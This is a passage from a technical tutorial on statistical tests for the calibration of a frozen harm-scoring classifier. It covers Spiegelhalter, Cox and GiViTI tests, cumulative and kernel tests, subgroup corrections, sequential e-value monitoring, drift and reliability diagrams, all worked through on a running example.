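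In the 1997 simulations by Hosmer and colleagues, a standardised Pearson test also beat the Hosmer-Lemeshow test at detecting a curve. That study predates EDGE, and the evidence for EDGE comes from Ebrahim, who proposed it. Ebrahim fixed the comparisons before running them and archived the code and every p-value, so other researchers can check the results. Until they do, EDGE is better used alongside an established test than in place of one.

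An analyst with enough labels can hold some cases back before fitting the model, then test the model on those cases as a frozen classifier. This test doesn't need the corrections for fitting.

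## Tests for a frozen classifier on fresh labels

A deployed classifier is usually frozen before anyone tests its calibration. The tester then needs only the scores and the labels, whatever kind of model produced the scores.

### One formula, different weights

Many tests for frozen classifiers use weighted sums of errors like those in the previous section, but without the correction for fitting. With s_i for the score of case i, y_i for its label and h(s_i) for a weight that depends only on the score, the sum divided by its standard deviation under calibration is

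Z = Σ h(s_i)(y_i − s_i) / √( Σ h(s_i)² s_i(1 − s_i) ).

If the cases are independent and no handful of them dominates the sum, Z approximately follows a standard normal distribution under calibration. (Weighted samples and dependent labels need a different standard deviation.)

The weight h(s) determines which faults the test can detect. Suppose the true probability for cases with score s is s + δ(s). The sum then has mean Σ h(s_i)δ(s_i), and Z is furthest from zero on average when h(s) is proportional to δ(s)/[s(1 − s)]. If every logit is too low by the same small amount, δ(s) is proportional to s(1 − s), so the best weight is 1 for every case. This is the earlier test of totals, which gave Z = 1.85 in the running example. If the logits are all slightly too close to zero, the best weight is the logit itself. When Σ h(s_i)δ(s_i) is zero, the test has practically no power, however large the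 errors are.

The normal approximation fails when positives are very rare. If 1,000 messages all have a score of 0.001, one harmful message is expected. The test of totals rejects whenever reviewers find three or more, which happens in 8% of samples even when the scores are right. Simulating the reference distribution by drawing labels from the scores, as in the bootstrap tests above, fixes this. No refitting is needed, so this works for every test in this section, including those with no standard table.

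### Spiegelhalter's test and standardised log loss

David Spiegelhalter's test, from 1986, starts from the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between label and score. Because each label is 0 or 1, the sum of squares splits into two parts:

Σ (y_i − s_i)² = Σ s_i(1 − s_i) + Σ (1 − 2s_i)(y_i − s_i).

The first part is the expected value under calibration, and the second is the deviation from it. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) defines the statistic as the deviation divided by its standard deviation. This is the general formula with h(s) = 1 − 2s.

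The same steps work for log loss, where the earlier formula for the deviance of a frozen classifier gives h(s) = −logit(s). *Bayesian Diagnostics for Chain Event Graphs* (2019) standardises log loss this way, subtracting the expected loss from the observed loss and dividing by the standard deviation. *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions* (2022) also compares realised and expected losses, but for forecasts of several quantities at once rather than yes-or-no outcomes.

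A loss well below its expected value (a negative Z) is also a sign of miscalibration, so the test must be two-sided. In the running example, the groups contribute as follows.

| Group | Labelled minus expected | Weight 1 − 2s | Contribution | Weight −logit(s) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0.96 | −1.9 | 3.89 | −7.8 |
| 2 | −4 | 0.90 | −3.6 | 2.94 | −11.8 |
| 3 | −2 | 0.80 | −1.6 | 2.20 | −4.4 |
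| 4 | +10 | 0.50 | +5.0 | 1.10 | +11.0 |
| 5 | +18 | −0.20 | −3.6 | −0.41 | −7.3 |
| Sum | +20 | | −5.7 | | −20.3 |
| Standard deviation | 10.8 | | 5.8 | | 16.8 |

Spiegelhalter's Z is −0.98 (p = 0.33), and the Z for log loss is −1.21 (p = 0.23). Neither test rejects calibration, although the Hosmer-Lemeshow test did on the same groups.

This happens because the scores have two faults with opposite effects on the loss. They are too low overall, which raises the loss because most messages have scores below 0.5 and more of them are harmful than the scores imply. They are also not extreme enough, which lowers the loss. In Spiegelhalter's sum, the error in overall level adds about 6.1 and the error in spread subtracts about 11.9, leaving −5.7. If the overall level had been right, the same error in spread would have given a Z of about −2.0.

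Both weights are zero at a score of 0.5 and change sign there, so neither test can detect errors in scores near 0.5. They also cannot detect that every score is ten percentage points too high if the scores are spread symmetrically around 0.5. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) criticises Spiegelhalter's test for judging calibration only globally and suggests a version with weights based on clinical usefulness. That version is still a single sum in which errors can cancel.

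One advantage of Spiegelhalter's weights over the logit is that they never exceed 1 in size. In the example, a harmful message with a score of one in a million, perhaps because its text was garbled, would move the Z for log loss by 0.8 but Spiegelhalter's Z by only 0.17. A harmful message with a score of exactly 0 would make the log loss infinite. Testers therefore usually clip extreme scores before taking logits, and they should fix the clipping point in advance.

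### Why Spiegelhalter's test suits only frozen classifiers

Ebrahim and El-Kotory advise against relying on Spiegelhalter's test because it rejected almost no models in their benchmark. But they applied it to fitted models, for which its standard deviation is too large. Fitting fixes the logit-weighted sum of the errors at zero, and 1 − 2s is nearly linear in the logit over most of the range, so Spiegelhalter's sum varies little.

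In the recalibrated version of the running example, Z has a standard deviation of about 0.24 instead of 1, so the cut-off of 1.96 is eight standard deviations away. So the p-value of 0.87 that Ebrahim and El-Kotory report for the birth-weight model is not evidence that the model fits.

A frozen classifier does not have this problem. Ebrahim (2026, *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*) ran eleven tests on the predictions of three neural networks that predict outcomes from a table of patients without being fitted to it. To measure the tests' size, he drew labels from the networks' own scores, so the scores were calibrated by construction. Every test, including Spiegelhalter's, rejected calibration in 4.5% to 5.9% of data sets.

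### Cox's intercept and slope

David Cox's test, from 1958, avoids the cancellation by measuring overall level and spread together. The tester fits the calibration regression

logit P(Y = 1) = a + b · logit(s)

to the fresh labels and tests the joint hypothesis that a = 0 and b = 1. One way is to compare the log-likelihood of the fitted line with that of the original scores. By Wilks' theorem, twice the gap has approximately a chi-square distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. Some software calls a version of this test the *unreliability index*.

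The score-test version does not require fitting the regression. It uses two of the weighted sums above, U₁ = Σ (y_i − s_i) and U₂ = Σ logit(s_i)(y_i − s_i), with U for the pair and V for their covariance matrix:

UᵀV⁻¹U, where V₁₁ = Σ v_i, V₁₂ = Σ v_i logit(s_i), V₂₂ = Σ v_i logit(s_i)² and v_i = s_i(1 − s_i).

In the running example, U₁ is 20, U₂ is 20.3, and V₁₁, V₁₂ and V₂₂ are 116.9, −104.5 and 281.8. The statistic is 11.1 on 2 degrees of freedom, with a p-value of 0.004. Its two components show the faults that the single sums missed. The overall level alone has Z = 1.85, and the spread has Z = 2.78 after adjusting for the overall level. The joint test adds their squares, 3.4 and 7.7, so the two faults cannot cancel.

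The likelihood version gives a test statistic of 11.7 (p = 0.003), with intercept a = 0.37 and slope b = 1.22. The 95% confidence interval for the slope, about 1.06 to 1.38, lies above 1, so the scores are not extreme enough. The fitted line crosses the line of perfect calibration at a score of about 0.16. Scores below 0.16 are too high and scores above it are too low, which matches the table of observed and expected counts.

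When the regression also estimates a slope, the intercept is easy to misread because it is the error in the logit at a score of 0.5, and few messages may have scores near that value. Many researchers therefore fix the slope at 1 and estimate the intercept separately to measure the error in the overall level of the scores. In the example, that intercept is only 0.17.

Cox's test cannot detect a curved calibration error if the best-fitting straight line is the one for perfect calibration. Ebrahim and El-Kotory blame this for the unreliability index's near-zero power in their benchmark. A simpler explanation is that they tested logistic models on the data used to fit them, where Cox's fitted intercept and slope are always 0 and 1. Their result therefore doesn't show how well Cox's test works on a frozen classifier.

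### The GiViTI belt

The GiViTI test extends Cox's regression with powers of the logit, so that the calibration curve can bend:

logit P(Y = 1) = a + b₁L + b₂L² + … + b_mL^m, where L = logit(s).

The procedure starts from the straight line and adds a higher power only if it improves the fit significantly. It then compares log-likelihoods as Cox's test does. Because the labels help to choose the degree m, an ordinary chi-square distribution would give p-values that are too small, so the test uses a reference distribution that allows for the choice. The software also draws the *calibration belt*, a confidence band around the curve. The scores are too low where the band lies wholly above the diagonal and too high where it lies wholly below.

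In the running example, no curve through the five groups could lower the deviance by more than about 1.3 compared with the straight line, and a single added term would have to lower it by 3.8 to be significant. The search therefore stops at the straight line, and the result is practically the same as that of Cox's test. Such agreement is common, and in Ebrahim's simulation of frozen models the two tests gave the same p-value for most data sets.

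They can also differ sharply. After fitting his model of hospital readmissions, Ebrahim froze it and tested it on another 34,994 patients. Cox's test gave a slope of 0.85 and a p-value of 0.001, while the GiViTI test gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁸. Scores were too high for the riskiest tenth of patients, who had a predicted readmission rate of 16.9% and an actual one of 15.2%, but they were too low in several of the middle tenths. A straight line fits that pattern poorly. (With so many patients, both tests detected errors that were below one percentage point for nine patients in ten.)

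The belt is less useful for errors that change direction several times, because a low-degree polynomial cannot fit them. High powers of the logit also make the test very sensitive to a few extreme scores.

### Cumulative differences

A tester who does not know what shape the error might have can add up the differences in order of score, as the Stute-Zhu test does for fitted models. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, study the running total

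C_k = (1/n) Σ (y_j − s_j), summed over the k lowest scores,

with ties in random order. On a plot of C_k against k/n, the slope between any two points is the average miscalibration of the scores between them, so the plot shows where the errors are without any bins.

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues summarise the plot by the largest distance of C_k from zero, which corresponds to the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, and by the *range* of C_k, which corresponds to the Kuiper statistic. The range is the maximum minus the minimum, with the starting value of zero included. They divide both statistics by the standard deviation of the final total, √(Σ s_i(1 − s_i))/n. In large samples, the results follow the distributions of the largest distance from zero and the range of a *Brownian motion*, the continuous version of a random walk. The 5% cut-offs are about 2.24 for the distance and 2.50 for the range.

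In the running example, the total before division by n falls to −8 after group 3 and ends at +20. The largest distance is 20, or 1.85 standard deviations (p = 0.13). The range is 28, or 2.59 standard deviations (p = 0.04), so it rejects calibration. (Between group ends the total could go further, which would only increase both statistics.)

The range equals the largest total error over any unbroken run of scores. Here that run is groups 4 and 5, where 28 more messages are harmful than expected, an average error of 7 percentage points. An earlier calculation showed how a tester could look at the labels and then pick the cut that makes the classifier look worst. Computing the range involves the same search, but the range's reference distribution accounts for that search, so its p-value is higher than that of the hand-picked grouping.

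The running total misses errors that alternate quickly between too high and too low along the score, because they cancel out. A more serious weakness for rare harms is that it is insensitive to errors at low scores, because it is measured against the standard deviation of the whole sample. Suppose that 16 of the 200 messages in group 1 were harmful instead of the expected 4. That is six standard deviations above the expected count for that group alone, but the 12 extra messages move the running total by only 1.1 standard deviations, far short of either cut-off. A tester who cares about low scores can run the test on them separately, using the standard deviation of that subset.

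### Kernel tests

Kernel tests, which Widmann and colleagues developed for classifiers with any number of classes, compare cases in pairs. A *kernel* k(s, t) measures how similar two scores are, from 1 for equal scores down towards 0 for distant ones. For yes-or-no labels, one version of the statistic is

T = Σ Σ (y_i − s_i)(y_j − s_j) k(s_i, s_j),

summed over all pairs of cases, including each case paired with itself. If scores in some region are all too low, cases there tend to have differences of the same sign, and their products add up. Under calibration T follows a weighted sum of chi-square variables, and a tester can get the p-value by drawing labels from the scores.

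Two choices of kernel connect this test to simpler ones. If k is always 1, T is the square of the total difference, so the test detects only errors in overall level. If k is 1 within each of the five groups and 0 between them, T is the sum of the squared group gaps. In the running example, this sum is 448, compared with an average of 117 under calibration, and the p-value is about 0.007. This is lower than the Hosmer-Lemeshow p-value of 0.030 because T does not divide by each group's variance, so the large gaps in groups 4 and 5 dominate it. For the same reason, T is insensitive to errors among very low scores.

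Most kernels lie between these extremes, and choosing their width is like choosing the number of groups. A wide kernel lets opposite errors at different scores cancel, while a narrow one uses few pairs and has little power. The tester has to choose the width without looking at the labels. The amount of computation in the direct calculation grows with the square of the number of cases, so 100,000 messages produce ten billion ordered pairs.

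### Which tests detect more

In his study of the three networks, Ebrahim also measured how often each test detected real miscalibration. He knew the true probabilities, so he could sort the results by the average gap between the scores and a smoothed curve of true probability. The detection rates pool results across different models, shares of positives and test sample sizes, which ranged from roughly 170 to 3,300 cases.

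| Test | Detected, average gap of 1 point | Detected, average gap of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Cox, GiViTI, EDGE | 40–42% | 98% |
| Hosmer-Lemeshow, ten groups | 35% | about 94% |
| Overall level only | among the lowest | 66% |

Spiegelhalter's test was also among the weakest. EDGE has a version for frozen classifiers, which adds the overall level as a fourth shape. Le Cessie's test did best at small gaps, detecting 56% of gaps of one percentage point. However, it compares cases by their inputs as well as their scores, so to use it on free text, a tester would first need a sensible measure of distance between messages.

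The ranking was similar in Ebrahim's separate simulation of frozen models with ten kinds of fault. Average power was 0.41 to 0.42 for Cox, GiViTI and EDGE, 0.34 for Hosmer-Lemeshow and 0.27 for Spiegelhalter. But when ten inputs per thousand had the wrong sign, the false-alarm rate was 35% for GiViTI and 16% for Cox, compared with 8% for EDGE with ten groups and 9% for Spiegelhalter. Much of this gap is due to how the tests weight the garbled cases. Cox and GiViTI multiply the difference for each garbled case by its extreme logit or a power of it, while Spiegelhalter's weights are bounded and EDGE averages the case with its neighbours. Ebrahim, who ran both studies, also developed EDGE, and neither study includes the cumulative or kernel tests.

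### Testing languages and harm categories separately

Errors in two languages can cancel at every score, as they do for kinds B and C in the toy example. In a variation on the running example, suppose half the messages are in language A and half in language B, with the same scores in both.

| Mean score | Expected in each language | Labelled, language A | Labelled, language B | Labelled, both | Expected, both |
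|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 14 | 6 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 33 | 17 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.60 | 60 | 70 | 50 | 120 | 120 |
| All | 102 | 127 | 77 | 204 | 204 |

The combined observed and predicted counts match exactly in every group, so Spiegelhalter's Z is 0, Cox's intercept and slope are 0 and 1, and the Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic is 0. The classifier is calibrated for the mixture of languages, but within each language the observed and predicted counts of harmful messages differ by 25, or 3.3 standard deviations (p = 0.001).

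Tygert and Ward found something similar in real data on coronary heart disease in 609 people. They fitted a model with six of the ten inputs. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test gave p = 0.82, but their running total gave a p-value below one in a million when they sorted people by predictions based on all ten inputs. This model was fitted rather than frozen, but a frozen classifier can have the same kind of hidden error.

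For a frozen classifier, the tester runs the chosen test on each subgroup. The tester should define the subgroups using information available without the labels being tested, such as language, message length, source or the topic of the prompt. A group defined as "harmful messages about weapons" would not work, because every label in it is positive. To test a harm category such as weapons, the tester needs a score and a yes-or-no label for that category on every message in the sample, including the harmless ones.

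Testing many subgroups makes a false alarm likely. With twenty independent subgroups, a perfectly specified classifier would fail at least one test at the 5% level in 64% of samples. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with twenty tests the classifier fails on a subgroup only if p < 0.0025. *Holm's method* is never less powerful than Bonferroni. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Both methods remain valid when subgroups overlap, as harm categories often do.

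Correcting for multiple comparisons makes a large difference in Ebrahim's readmission data. In the validation half, six of the ten risk groups had counts more than 1.96 standard deviations from the expected values, but only one was beyond 2.80, the limit that allows for ten comparisons.

The correction also reduces power. A single-sum test at p < 0.0025 needs nearly twice as many labels as one at p < 0.05 to detect the same error 80% of the time, so testing many small subgroups may reveal little. If the subgroups do not overlap, the sum of their squared Z values gives one overall test, with as many degrees of freedom as subgroups. For the two languages above, the sum is 21.4 on 2 degrees of freedom (p = 0.00002).

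When the classifier is miscalibrated overall, many subgroups may fail for the same reason. To check whether calibration differs between languages, the tester can fit Cox's regression to all messages and then add a separate intercept and slope for each language. The difference in deviance between the two fits tests the added terms.

### Choosing the primary test in advance

On the same 1,000 labels, the tests in this section gave p-values from 0.003 to 0.33. Someone who ran them all could report whichever verdict suited them. The tester should therefore name one primary test before seeing the labels and choose it by how the operator uses the scores:

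- If the operator adds up scores to estimate the amount of harmful material, test the overall level, with a weight of 1 for every case.
- If a filter acts at one threshold, test the total in a band around it. For a threshold of 0.8, that could mean a weight of 1 for scores between 0.7 and 0.9 and 0 elsewhere.
- If the scores matter across the whole range, use Cox's joint test and report the intercept and slope with confidence intervals.
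- If a curved error is likely and the sample is large, use the GiViTI test instead.
- If garbled inputs are likely and should not decide the result, use a grouped test with ten groups.

The plan should also fix the significance level, the clipping point, any bands or groups, and the list of subgroups with their correction. If two tests are equally important, each can use half of the 5% significance level. The tester can still run other tests to find where the scores go wrong, but their p-values are exploratory, and a fault found only by these tests needs confirmation on new labels.

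## Testing calibration as labels arrive

The tests for frozen classifiers assume that the tester decided how many labels to collect before seeing any of them. On a live service, reviewers keep labelling new messages, and the operator wants to detect miscalibration as soon as possible. Rerunning an ordinary test after each batch and stopping at the first rejection causes too many false alarms.

### Why repeated testing causes false alarms

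Suppose a tester collects 1,000 labels in ten batches and, after each batch, runs a 5% test on all the labels so far. A calibrated classifier will fail at least one of the ten tests 19% of the time. This overall false-alarm rate would be 40% if the tests were independent, but they share labels, so their results are correlated. The table shows the rate for other numbers of equally spaced two-sided tests, calculated with the normal approximation.

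| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

If testing never stops, a false alarm is certain eventually. A stricter cut-off can control the overall false-alarm rate if the tester fixes the schedule in advance. With ten equally spaced tests, rejecting only when p is below about 0.011 brings that rate back to 5%. But the guarantee no longer holds if the tester gets p = 0.06 on the last test and then decides to label another 500 messages and test again, because the schedule didn't include that test.

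### A running total that allows stopping at any time

An *e-value* is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2022), in *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, construct one for calibration by comparing each score with a rival probability. The tester starts with a total of 1 and repeats three steps for each message:

1. Before seeing the label, choose a rival probability q for the message's score p.
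2. If the label is positive, multiply the total by q/p.
3. If the label is negative, multiply the total by (1 − q)/(1 − p).

If the score is right, the label is positive with probability p, and the expected factor is

p · q/p + (1 − p) · (1 − q)/(1 − p) = q + (1 − q) = 1.

The total therefore stays constant on average, whatever rivals the tester chooses. Statisticians call such a process a *test martingale*. It behaves like the bankroll of a sceptic who starts with 1 and repeatedly bets all of it against the scores at fair odds.

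By *Ville's inequality*, a non-negative process of this kind that starts at 1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If more than 5% of runs reached 20, and the tester stopped each of them there, the average total on stopping would exceed 1, which is impossible for such a process. The tester can therefore check the total after every label, stop or continue for any reason, and reject calibration if the total ever reaches 20. At any moment, 1 divided by the highest total so far is a valid p-value.

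Suppose every message has a score of 0.25 and the rival is 0.30. Each harmful message multiplies the total by 1.2, and each harmless one multiplies it by 0.933. If 30% of messages are harmful, the logarithm of the total grows by an average of 0.0064 per label. At that rate, it takes about 470 labels to reach the required log 20, or 3.0.

About half of the runs reach 20 within 360 labels, but it takes about 690 for 80% to get there. A one-sided test of the totals with a fixed sample needs only about 480 labels for 80% power. Being able to stop early therefore often saves labels, but the tester must be prepared to collect more than a fixed-sample test would need.

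### Choosing the rival

The logarithm of the total equals the summed log loss of the scores minus that of the rivals. The total therefore tends to grow only if the rivals predict the labels better than the scores do. In the next table, the score stays at 0.25 and the true rate at 0.30 while the rival varies. The last column shows the total after 470 labels if its logarithm changes at the average rate.

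| Rival | Factor if harmful | Factor if harmless | Typical total after 470 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.067 | 0.00004 |
| 0.27 | 1.08 | 0.973 | 7 |
| 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.933 | 20 |
| 0.35 | 1.40 | 0.867 | 1.4 |
| 0.40 | 1.60 | 0.800 | 0.0008 |

A rival of 0.20 fails because it is on the wrong side of the score, and a rival of 0.40 fails because it is too far away, though on the correct side. The average factor for 0.40 is 1.04, but a few very lucky runs produce that average while the typical total shrinks, so Henzi and colleagues measure power by the average growth of the logarithm. Bad rivals reduce power but do not cause false alarms, so a rival close to the score is usually safer.

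A tester who is unsure which rival to use can run a separate total for each of several rivals and average the totals, since an average of e-values is also an e-value. With five rivals, the average is at least 20 once the largest total reaches 100. The total for the rival of 0.30 takes about 720 labels to reach 100.

Real messages have different scores, so the tester needs a rule that gives a rival for each score. One rule adds 0.25 to every logit, which turns a score of 0.25 into 0.30. The rule can also use the message's language. The total then tests calibration within each language and can reveal opposite errors that cancel out when the languages are combined.

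The tester can learn the rule from data, but only from earlier labels. In the running example, if the tester computed each group's observed share from all 1,000 labels and used it as the rival for those same labels, the total would be about 650. That total would be worthless as evidence, because the same procedure would give a calibrated classifier a total above 20 about 30% of the time.

Suppose the observed shares in the example are the true rates, and the tester learns the rivals from 500 labels and computes the total on the other 500, so that no label is used for both. If the tester knew the rates exactly, the typical total would be about 26. Estimating five rates from 100 labels each introduces errors that reduce it to about 2.

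### The safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test

The safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test, or eHL, learns its rivals by *isotonic regression*, which finds the best-fitting curve of label frequency against score that never decreases. The practical version has four steps:

1. Choose half of the cases at random and fit the curve to their scores and labels.
2. Pull the curve slightly away from 0 and 1, because a rival of exactly 0 or 1 could reduce the total to zero for good.
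3. Read off rivals for the remaining cases and multiply their factors together.
4. Repeat with other random splits, average the results, and reject calibration if the average exceeds 20.

Henzi and colleagues prove that an ideal version of the test, which averages over every possible order of the cases, will detect essentially any miscalibration if the sample is large enough, including miscalibration that the never-decreasing curve cannot follow exactly. Realistic samples have too many possible orders for the ideal version to be computed, and the proof does not cover the practical version.

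In their simulations, the researchers fitted a straight-line logistic model to one data set and tested it on another of the same size, between 1,024 and 8,192 cases. The practical test rejected calibrated scores in at most 1.0% of samples, compared with 4.5% to 6.2% for the ordinary Hosmer-Lemeshow test. It reliably detected a slight curve in samples of more than 2,000 but had less power than the ordinary test throughout. Its power was close to that of the ordinary test when the researchers used the true probabilities as rivals, so most of the loss came from estimating the rivals from data.

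They also tested predictions of credit card default on 6,000 customers in Taiwan. The e-value was 7 × 10²⁸ for a logistic regression and 20.04 after recalibration. Other random splits gave e-values from about 16 to 27 for the recalibrated model, so whether the test rejected calibration at the 5% level depended on which splits were drawn, even though it averaged over 10,000 of them.

Henzi and colleagues present the instability of the ordinary test as a reason to prefer theirs. For the same recalibrated scores, 80 versions of the ordinary test gave p-values from 0.00 to 0.91. That range exaggerates the instability, because recalibration had produced many tied scores and two of the five grouping rules sorted tied cases by their labels, which makes the p-values from those two rules invalid. The test never rejected calibration under the two rules that formed groups of similar size without using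 the labels. It did reject in 5 of the 16 versions that used equal-width groups, so some of the instability is real.

This test uses e-values but still needs a fixed sample, because its random splits mix early and late cases. Henzi and colleagues leave a label-by-label version to future work. If the classifier does not change, a tester can still apply the test to each month's labels separately and multiply the monthly e-values. The product is valid even if the tester looks at the results so far before deciding whether to collect another month of labels.

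### Why the 2026 benchmark found almost no rejections

eHL is the e-value test that rejected almost no models in the benchmark, and Ebrahim and El-Kotory advise against relying on it alone. According to Ebrahim's thesis, its power was below 1% against every slight fault. In one setting with 1,000 cases, about 95% of the e-values were below 1, which means that the learned rivals usually predicted worse than the slightly wrong model.

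This is good evidence that eHL is a poor choice for checking a small fitted model on a fixed sample, but much weaker evidence about monitoring a frozen classifier. The benchmark tested each model on the data used to fit it, so the model's scores had been fitted to the labels in both halves of every split, while the rival scores had been fitted to only one half. The benchmark also ran every test once on a sample of fixed size, so eHL could not use its main advantage.

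The faults were also very small. In the benchmark's slight version of the omitted squared term, the true probability at the low end of the input's range was 0.01, compared with 0.007 on a straight line through the other two fixed points. In the fault that Henzi and colleagues call slight, the true probability there is 0.05. Even the better tests usually missed the benchmark's version. With 2,000 cases, McCullagh's test detected it in 20% of data sets and the Hosmer-Lemeshow test in 11%.

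### Testing forecasts day by day

Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, use running totals to test forecasts of quantities such as temperature and wind speed, where each forecast is a whole distribution instead of a single probability. For each day, they calculate the probability the forecast gave to values below the actual outcome. If the forecasts are calibrated, these numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They learn a rival, uneven distribution from earlier days and multiply the running total by its density at the new number.

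In simulations with 360 days, the running totals had about as much power as ordinary tests if they could reject at any time, but less if only the final total counted. Rivals with two parameters generally did better than flexible curves, although the difference shrank in larger samples. This suggests starting with a simple rival for a classifier too, such as an intercept and slope on the logit scale.

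Wind forecasts for the German city of Schwerin show why it matters to follow the total over time. By the end of 2011 the total had passed ten million, which is overwhelming evidence of miscalibration. It then fell almost to zero, because the forecasts' bias changed direction while the rival was still betting on the old bias. Over the whole period of about five years, the two biases largely cancelled and a histogram of the results looked nearly even, so a single test at the end could easily have missed both.

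### Delayed labels

A three-day weather forecast is made before the outcomes of the previous two forecasts are known, so it cannot use them. If those outcomes are related to the new forecast's outcome, multiplying all the factors can produce false alarms. For a delay of h steps, Arnold and colleagues split the cases into h interleaved series, keep a separate total and rival for each series, and average the totals.

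Stopping at any time then requires a stricter rule. The tester averages the highest value each series has reached and rejects when the average reaches 20 · e · log h, where h is the delay in steps and e is about 2.718. The threshold is about 60 for a delay of three steps and 106 for seven. Each series also uses only a fraction of the labels, so the method suits short delays.

When messages are independent, slow reviewing does not require this correction. The tester should still add messages to the total in the order the classifier scored them, waiting for any missing label, because adding them as labels arrive can cause false alarms. If reviewers confirm harmful messages faster than they clear harmless ones, the earliest labels contain too many positives, and the total grows even if the scores are right.

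### Drift

A classifier that was calibrated at launch can become miscalibrated as its traffic changes. A single running total may be slow to detect this because it shrinks while the classifier is calibrated. With a score of 0.25 and a fixed alternative of 0.30, 1,000 labels from a calibrated classifier typically reduce the total to about 0.002. If the true rate then rises to 0.30, the total takes about 1,430 more labels to reach 20, compared with about 470 if it had started at 1 when the rate changed.

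Starting a new total every month avoids most of this delay. With twelve totals in a year, the operator can reject when any of them reaches 240, which keeps the year's false-alarm rate at or below 5%. A total that starts when the drift begins then reaches 240 after about 860 labels.

A rejection shows that the scores were wrong at some point after that total began, but not that they are still wrong. In Schwerin, a correction based on the bias up to 2011 would have made the later forecasts worse. An operator should therefore use the most recent labels to check the direction of the error before recalibrating, and start a new total once the scores change.

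## Reliability diagrams and the size of miscalibration

A rejection shows that some of a classifier's scores are wrong. To decide what to do, an operator also needs to know which ones, in which direction and by how much. A *reliability diagram* shows this by plotting observed frequency against score. Scores are well calibrated where the points lie on the diagonal, too low where they lie above it, and too high where they lie below it.

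### Drawing the diagram

The traditional method sorts the cases into bins and plots one point per bin. In the running example, the five groups give the following points. The last column shows 95% Wilson intervals, which are more accurate for small counts than intervals based on the normal approximation.

| Group | Mean score | Observed share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 0.3% to 3.6% |
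| 2 | 5% | 3% | 1.4% to 6.4% |
| 3 | 10% | 9% | 5.8% to 13.8% |
| 4 | 25% | 30% | 24.1% to 36.7% |
| 5 | 60% | 69% | 62.3% to 75.0% |

Only the top group's interval excludes its mean score. Each point should be plotted at its bin's mean score rather than the bin's midpoint. If a bin runs from 0 to 0.1 and its scores average 0.02, a calibrated classifier will have about 2% positives there. Plotting that share at 0.05 would make the scores look too high.

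Bins can have equal width or hold equal numbers of cases. For rare harms, equal-width bins put nearly all messages into the lowest bin. Bins with equal numbers of cases avoid this. A logit scale on both axes also helps, because it spreads out the low scores.

A reliability diagram can depend heavily on the choice of bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, drew diagrams for 86 daily rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger. For one forecasting method, the diagram changed drastically when they used ten or eleven bins instead of nine.

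A smoother replaces the bins with a window that slides along the scores. Loess, for example, fits a small weighted regression around each score, giving the nearest cases the most weight, and plots the fitted value. The analyst still has to choose the window's width, since a narrow window follows noise and a wide one flattens real bends. Van Calster and colleagues recommend loess or spline curves and cite a suggested minimum of 200 positive and 200 negative cases, which the running example just meets with 224 harmful messages. In smaller samples, they consider it defensible to report only the calibration intercept and slope.

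Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan avoid the choice of width with a method they call CORP, which uses isotonic regression, the never-decreasing curve that the safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test also uses. The *pool-adjacent-violators* algorithm computes the curve in three steps:

1. Sort the cases by score and treat each label as a block of its own.
2. Wherever a block has a lower frequency of positives than the block before it, merge the two.
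3. Repeat until the frequencies never fall.

Suppose five messages, in order of increasing score, have the labels 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1. The second label is higher than the third, so those two messages merge into a bin with a frequency of 1/2. This is higher than the fourth label, so the fourth message joins the bin and the frequency becomes 1/3. The curve is then 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1. Each flat stretch is a bin determined by the data, so two analysts with the same data get the same diagram.

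In simulations with rising calibration curves, CORP estimated the true curve more accurately than every binning rule the researchers tried, at all sample sizes. The CORP curve is flat where the true frequency falls as the score rises, so an analyst who suspects such a fall should also draw a smoothed curve.

### Bands and histograms

Uncertainty bands come in two kinds. A *consistency band* surrounds the diagonal and shows where the curve would usually fall if the scores were right. A *confidence band* surrounds the estimated curve and shows which true frequencies are compatible with the data. For the top group in the example, the observed frequency of 69% lies outside the 95% consistency band of 53% to 67%, and the mean score of 60% lies outside the confidence interval of 62% to 75%.

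For CORP, an analyst can obtain either band by repeatedly drawing new labels and recomputing the curve. Drawing the labels from the original scores gives a consistency band, and drawing them from the isotonic curve gives a confidence band.

Each of these bands is valid only for a single score. With ten bins and a calibrated classifier, at least one point falls outside its 95% band in 40% of samples. In their work on honest calibration assessment, Dimitriadis and colleagues constructed wider bands that contain the whole calibration curve with the stated confidence. They applied these bands to a large data set on low birth weight. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test clearly rejected the model, but the bands included the diagonal everywhere and showed that the model was very well calibrated for the small probabilities that mattered most.

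A histogram of the scores belongs under the diagram, because a large gap at a given score matters little overall if almost no messages have that score. Van Calster and colleagues list a plot of the score distribution, drawn separately for positive and negative cases, among the essential items to report.

### Expected calibration error

The most common single number for the size of the gaps is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). With n_b cases in bin b, observed frequency ȳ_b and mean score s̄_b,

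ECE = Σ (n_b/n) · |ȳ_b − s̄_b|.

In the running example, the gaps are 1, 2, 1, 5 and 9 percentage points, and the ECE is their average, 0.036.

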